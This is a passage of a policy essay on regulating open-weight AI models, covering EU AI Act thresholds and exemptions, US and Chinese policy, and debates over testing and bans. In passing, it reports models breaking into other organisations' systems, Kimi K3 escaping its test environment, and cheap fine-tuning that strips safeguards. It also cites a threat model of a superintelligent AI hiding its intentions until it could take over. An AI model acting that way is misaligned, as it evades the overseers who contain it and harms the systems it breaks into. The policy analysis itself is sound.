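In 2024, the nonprofit Partnership on AI and the code-sharing site GitHub held a workshop on this question. Partnership on AI's *Risk Mitigation Strategies for the Open Foundation Model Value Chain* divides 15 safeguards among original developers, people who adapt models, hosting services and application developers. Most prevention falls to the original developer, which chooses the training data and has the model first. One company may fill all four roles for a closed model, but the roles are usually separate for an open-weight model, and each party can assume that another has dealt with a risk.

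EU law places its heaviest duties on the original developer:

| Work | Who is best placed to do it | What EU law requires of developers of the most capable models |
|---|---|---|
| Testing before release | Original developer | Evaluation with state-of-the-art tools, including adversarial testing |
| Lasting protections | Original developer | Measures to reduce serious risks, without a prescribed method |
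| Release decision | Original developer | Notice to the European Commission, but no licence |
| Testing after release | Government institutes and other outside evaluators | Cooperation if the Commission evaluates the model |
| Monitoring | Hosting sites, cloud companies and security firms | Reports of serious incidents |
| Stronger defences | Software makers, hospitals and governments | Nothing specific |

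### The EU's open-source exemption

The EU's AI Act regulates general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that a provider, usually the company that develops a model and offers it under its own name, must keep technical documentation for regulators and give information to companies that build on the model. The provider must also have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. A provider from outside the EU needs a representative there.

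Open-source developers don't have to provide the documentation or appoint a representative. To qualify under the European Commission's *Article 53*, they must use a licence that lets people use, modify and distribute the model, and make information about its weights, architecture and use public. They also can't make money from the licence. PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice* reports that a model is disqualified if the developer charges for commercial use or collects personal data from people who want access, unless the data is collected strictly for security. GLM-5.3 might not qualify, because its licence requires the largest companies to undergo a safety review before offering the model to customers.

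The exemption does not cover models with "systemic risk", meaning those whose abilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models and could cause large-scale harm. The Act presumes that a model poses this risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic calculations a computer performs. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model reaching the threshold, or of learning that the model will reach it, and can argue that the model does not pose systemic risk. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk.

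This second route matters for open-weight models. A common rule of thumb is

training FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters used per token × training tokens

Many large models use only some of their parameters for each token. A model that has 700 billion parameters, uses 40 billion per token and trains on 30 trillion tokens requires 6 × (4 × 10¹⁰) × (3 × 10¹³) = 7.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is below the threshold. Later training also counts and could push the total above it. But a model could plausibly be good at hacking without triggering the presumption, and the Commission would then have to notice and designate it.

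The developer of a model with systemic risk must evaluate it, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model against theft. Some of these duties suit open-weight models badly. For example, protecting the weights against theft matters only until they are released for anyone to download. But the duty to evaluate could be very useful if the Commission asked for a tampering evaluation.

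Developers can show that they comply by following a voluntary code of practice. According to the Centre for Future Generations, the code acknowledges that misuse of open-weight models is hard to monitor, and encourages developers to focus on pre-release safeguards, clear documentation and warnings to companies that use the model.

### When someone who modifies a model becomes responsible

Someone who fine-tunes a model becomes a provider only if the modification takes more than a third of the computation used to train the original. If the original figure is unknown, the threshold is a third of 10²⁵ FLOP for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ FLOP for any other, according to WilmerHale's *European Commission Issues Guidelines for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models* (2025).

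Removing safeguards takes far less compute than this. By the same rule of thumb, the longest fine-tuning attack by O'Brien and colleagues (6.9 billion parameters, 300 million tokens) took 6 × (6.9 × 10⁹) × (3 × 10⁸) ≈ 1.2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, about 1/2,700 of even the lower fallback limit. People who publish uncensored models will therefore almost never have a provider's duties, and those who do cross the limit need only document their own changes. The rule spares thousands of harmless hobbyists and small companies paperwork they could not manage, but it also leaves the original developer as the only party with a legal duty to consider what modified copies could do.

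Responsibility can also shift when a model enters the EU inside another product. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked* explains that the original developer normally remains the model's provider. But if the developer has clearly excluded such use in the EU, the company that brings the product in becomes the provider and would have to answer for a model whose training it did not observe.

### Enforcement so far

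The duties for general-purpose models began on August 2, 2025, and the Commission's power to enforce them began a year later. Models already on the EU market when the duties began have until August 2, 2027 to comply. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, gives the maximum fine as 3% of global turnover or €15 million. The Commission's AI Office can also have a model restricted, withdrawn or recalled (Soares, 2026, *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*). For an open-weight model, a recall could close the developer's own service in the EU and the model's download page, but it would not delete copies people have already downloaded.

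The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, with extra questions for providers of models with systemic risk, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. 虎嗅网's *当“未发布AI模型”进入法律视野* (2026), a Chinese legal commentary, puts the number of recipients at more than 30 and notes that the Commission has not published the full list. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether Z.ai or Moonshot received a request. The questions cover security, outside evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models, according to Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026). A developer of open-weight models could answer the monitoring questions only for use on its own servers.

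In November the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more information about incidents in which their models had broken into other organisations' systems. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, also describes an open letter from three civil society groups calling on the EU to verify what companies report about their computing use and test results. This gap matters because the 10²⁵ threshold depends on a figure that the developer supplies. A 2026 regulation on EUR-Lex, the EU's database of laws, provides for independent experts to evaluate models on the Commission's behalf. These experts could download an open-weight model's weights themselves, so access to training records and unpublished test results would help them more than access to the weights.

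Staffing limits how much of this the AI Office can do. In June, 40 of its 140 staff worked on AI safety (Agence Europe, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*), and the unit that evaluates models has 36 people (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*).

Lawyers also disagree about when the duties begin. The Act excludes models used only for research and development before they reach the market, but the Commission told Soares that the duties apply from the start of a model's large pretraining run. If the Commission is wrong, a developer whose first release is the model's weights would come under the Act only when it loses control of them. Releasing the model through an API first avoids this problem because API access also counts as placing a model on the market.

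### American policy since 2024

The US government considered restricting open weights in 2024 and decided against it. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the Commerce Department, compared three options: restricting the weights of certain models, monitoring the risks while building the capacity to respond, and leaving openness alone or promoting it. NTIA's *Restrict the Availability of Model Weights For Dual-Use Foundation Models* acknowledges that restrictions could make biological weapons harder to develop, but says they could slow safety research and drive investment abroad, and that the risks would persist if other countries did not follow. NTIA recommended monitoring. In January 2025, President Trump rescinded the executive order that had called for the report.

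An executive order in June 2026 called for a voluntary testing framework. Lawfare's October 2026 analysis, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, reports that the framework would give the government access to top models up to 30 days before release, and that the order disclaims any licensing requirement. In *US Government’s AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, MacCarthy (2026) calls the framework voluntary in name only, since companies that refuse to cooperate could face export controls.

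The framework apparently excludes open-weight models, both American and Chinese, which MacCarthy attributes partly to a campaign by the chipmaker Nvidia and a group of smaller technology companies. The administration has published so little about the framework that this exclusion is uncertain, and it is also unclear how a foreign developer's closed model would be treated. In early November the administration was still refusing to release information about the framework, according to The Information. CAISI does test Chinese open-weight models, as it did with Kimi K3 before the weights came out, but testing a model does not give it the power to stop the release.

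The government has threatened Chinese developers for a different reason. In July, after US officials accused Moonshot of copying American models, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent raised the possibility of sanctions and of adding companies to the Entity List, which restricts what American firms can sell them. In *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models*, Uren (2026) thinks an outright ban on Chinese open-weight models would be a mistake because they fill a gap that American companies leave. Sanctions might make it harder for Moonshot to build its next model, but people would still have the weights it has already released.

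Some states have gone further than the federal government. 虎嗅网 reports that California's SB 53 counts the computing power used for retraining towards its threshold and that an Illinois law covers development as well as deployment, although the main disclosure duties still apply at deployment.

### Chinese rules and company practice

China's 2023 Interim Measures for generative AI services apply to open and closed models alike. The Centre for Future Generations says they deal mainly with content control, intellectual property and users' rights, and less with testing for unexpected abilities. The government has also promoted AI as a global public good, which is consistent with giving models away. But Uren cites reports from July that the government was considering export controls on new open-weight models, and he doubts it will tolerate powerful models with removable safeguards for long.

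So far, the visible precautions have come from companies. Z.ai delayed releasing GLM-5.3's weights, and Moonshot reduced Kimi K3.1 Pro's ability to write exploits. Both have commercial reasons not to go much further. Speaking about acceptance overseas, Zixuan Li of Z.ai said in November 2025 that the company had to be open "for people to use our models".

Chinese developers could also face conflicting demands from the EU and China. 虎嗅网's *欧盟的“有条件需要* (2026) notes that none of the leading Chinese model developers had signed the EU's code on labelling AI-generated content. It suggests that seeking EU approval could conflict with Chinese limits on exporting advanced weights, while staying out could make compliance more expensive and leave them with no say in the rules.

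### Should open and closed models have the same duties?

MacCarthy, who teaches technology policy at Georgetown University, argues that a developer should have to reduce foreseeable risks to an acceptable level whether or not it releases the weights. Meta's closed model Muse Spark 1.1 got into another company's systems during a cybersecurity test, and Meta plans to publish the weights of its successor, Muse Spark 1.2. MacCarthy thinks that plan should not excuse Meta from testing the new model as rigorously as the old one. Open-weight models can also misbehave in ordinary use. He cites researchers who found that Kimi K3 had escaped its test environment, though it did not break into anyone else's systems.

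The usual objection to mandatory safeguards is that they are pointless if anyone can remove them. MacCarthy replies that people can also defeat a closed model's safeguards, through distillation or fine-tuning. This is not very convincing, because distillation produces a different and possibly weaker model, and a closed developer decides who may fine-tune and can revoke their access. A better reply is that the law should require acceptable risk rather than particular safeguards. A closed developer could then rely partly on filters and monitoring, while an open-weight developer would have to show that the model was acceptable without them. The same rule would apply to both, but it would be harder to meet for a dangerous open-weight model. Partnership on AI similarly suggests that open models should face a higher bar because developers can do less after release.

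Cost is a more serious objection for small developers than for large ones. Suppose a processor performs 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second and costs $100 a day to rent, the price implied by Lambert's estimate for Nvidia H100s. Training a model with 10²⁵ FLOP would take about 290,000 processor-days and cost about $29 million. A $1 million tampering evaluation would add 3–4%. For a model trained with a hundredth of the compute, the same evaluation could cost more than the training run. This is a good reason to keep a threshold and designate smaller models that turn out to be dangerous.

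### The July letter and the fear of concentrated power

The July 2026 industry letter in favour of open weights gained signatures after its launch. Tech Policy Press counted 35 companies that month. In August, *Open Questions On Open Weights*, by Scott Alexander of Astral Codex Ten, mentioned OpenAI, Nvidia, Amazon, Meta and over a hundred other signatories. Anthropic did not sign, and said it supported open-weight models without dangerous capabilities. This left unclear what it wanted to happen to models that have them.

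Alexander is neutral on open weights but takes the worry about power seriously. A model belongs to people only if they can run it themselves, while a company lets them use a closed model for now, on its own terms. If AI becomes central to the economy, he thinks this difference could decide whether people are independent or live as "corporate serfs".

Companies on both sides have money at stake. Nvidia sells and Amazon rents out the processors that open-weight models run on. Uren repeats a claim by an anonymous source close to the Trump administration that every few months leading AI companies or their allies lobby for a ban on open-weight models. Rules that leading AI companies help write could protect them from cheaper competitors.

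A duty to test threatens competition much less than a power to forbid release. Officials who can block a release for unpublished reasons could favour companies they like, and the secrecy of the American framework makes this hard to rule out. A law could reduce this risk by publishing its criteria, setting a deadline for decisions and allowing appeals. Even then, the law would have some effect on who holds power, because a rule that stops a dangerous open-weight model leaves the equivalent closed model in the hands of the company that made it. Anyone who accepts such a rule has to think that the danger from releasing the open-weight model is worse than leaving that power with the company.

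### Would only outlaws have the weights?

Another common argument against a ban is that it would affect only people who obey it. MacCarthy quotes the technology reporter Tony Peng, who expects American companies and researchers would lose access while criminals abroad downloaded the model. MacCarthy compares this to the argument against gun control, and replies that governments usefully prohibit many things that some people do anyway. Most users get models through Hugging Face or run them on servers from companies such as Amazon, Google and Microsoft, all within reach of US law. A banned model would be harder to find and unattractive to ordinary businesses.

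He is probably right about casual misusers, but a group planning a serious attack needs only one copy. A ban would also take the model from defenders. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 on its own hardware to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events from the July break-in, and finished in hours what would normally have taken days.

These difficulties arise mainly when a government bans a model after people have downloaded it. A duty to test before publication applies while the developer has the only copies, and a developer large enough to train such a model is much easier to find than a criminal who has a copy. If the developer keeps the weights private because of the test results, criminals can't get them unless someone steals them.

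### Waiting for a first limited harm

Alexander expects open-weight models to become too dangerous to remain legal, but advises people worried about AI not to campaign for a ban yet. In his view, governments resist preparing for disasters and then react strongly, even excessively, after a small one. He therefore thinks campaigning in advance is worth the political drawbacks only when the first warning would come too late. He thinks it would for a takeover by a superintelligent AI, which would hide its intentions until it could win, but not for criminals using open-weight models.

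If criminals caused billions of dollars of damage through hacking, the government would step in long before the internet collapsed. Alexander applies the same reasoning to biological weapons. Most attempts by non-state groups have killed nobody, and AI would make attacks twice as effective before it made them a thousand times as effective. An AI-assisted anthrax attack that killed two people would be enough to cause a panic and a ban.

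The best counterargument, as Alexander acknowledges, is that bioterrorism is rare and AI improves quickly, so there might be no small attack before a catastrophic one became possible. If serious attempts occur at random, on average once every two years, and models take a year to go from helping attackers slightly to helping them enormously, the chance of no attempt during that year is e^−0.5 ≈ 61%. Alexander expects AI to make attempts more frequent as well as more deadly. If the frequency doubled, the chance would fall to e^−1 ≈ 37%, which is still high for a plan that depends on a warning. He also hopes that hacking would alert people first, but a government might respond with rules that do little about biology.

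Waiting is also riskier with open-weight models than with closed ones. The export controls on Fable 5 support Alexander's view that governments can react quickly, but they worked because Anthropic could switch the model off. A ban after the first attack with an open-weight model would leave that model in circulation, and investigators might not know which model the attacker had used.

Alexander's advice is about how a political movement should use its limited influence, and he does not object to good policies that happen to make open weights harder to release. A government could follow most of his advice and still require tampering evaluations now. It would also learn from the results how much worse the next attack could be.

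### Rules that stop at the border

National rules have limited effect on models that people can download from another country. Suppose an American developer could publish a model with a dangerous ability in March, and a Chinese developer could publish an equivalent in May. An American law that held back the first model until September would delay attackers by two months instead of six, because they could use the Chinese model from May. If the Chinese developer was ready first, the law would not delay attackers at all. This is often the case in late 2026, since most leading open-weight models are Chinese.

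The EU's rules apply to foreign developers who offer their models in the EU. The rules can give a European hospital some confidence that the company behind an AI service has assessed the model's risks, but they do little to protect the hospital from a criminal outside the EU who attacks it using downloaded weights, particularly if the developer never offered that model in the EU.

MacCarthy wants the US to use its market in a similar way, by making access conditional on safety tests for open and closed models, foreign and domestic. Chinese companies that want customers abroad would then have a reason to test, and the US would have something to offer in negotiations with China. The effect depends on how much a developer needs those customers. One that mainly wants influence, or sells mostly at home, could still publish the weights without testing.

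The country where a model is developed can block its release directly, so China's decision on export controls may affect global risk more than anything the EU or US does about Chinese models. However, export controls might serve China's commercial interests more than safety, and they would not cover models developed elsewhere.

Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* that the EU has backed a proposal by Finland and Norway, signed by 20 other countries, for an international body to monitor AI safety. The US opposes international regulation. MacCarthy thinks the US and China could still cooperate on narrow technical dangers, as they already do against child abuse networks and online scams. For open-weight models, the two governments could begin by requiring the same tampering evaluation before publication and exchanging the results, without having to agree on a ban.
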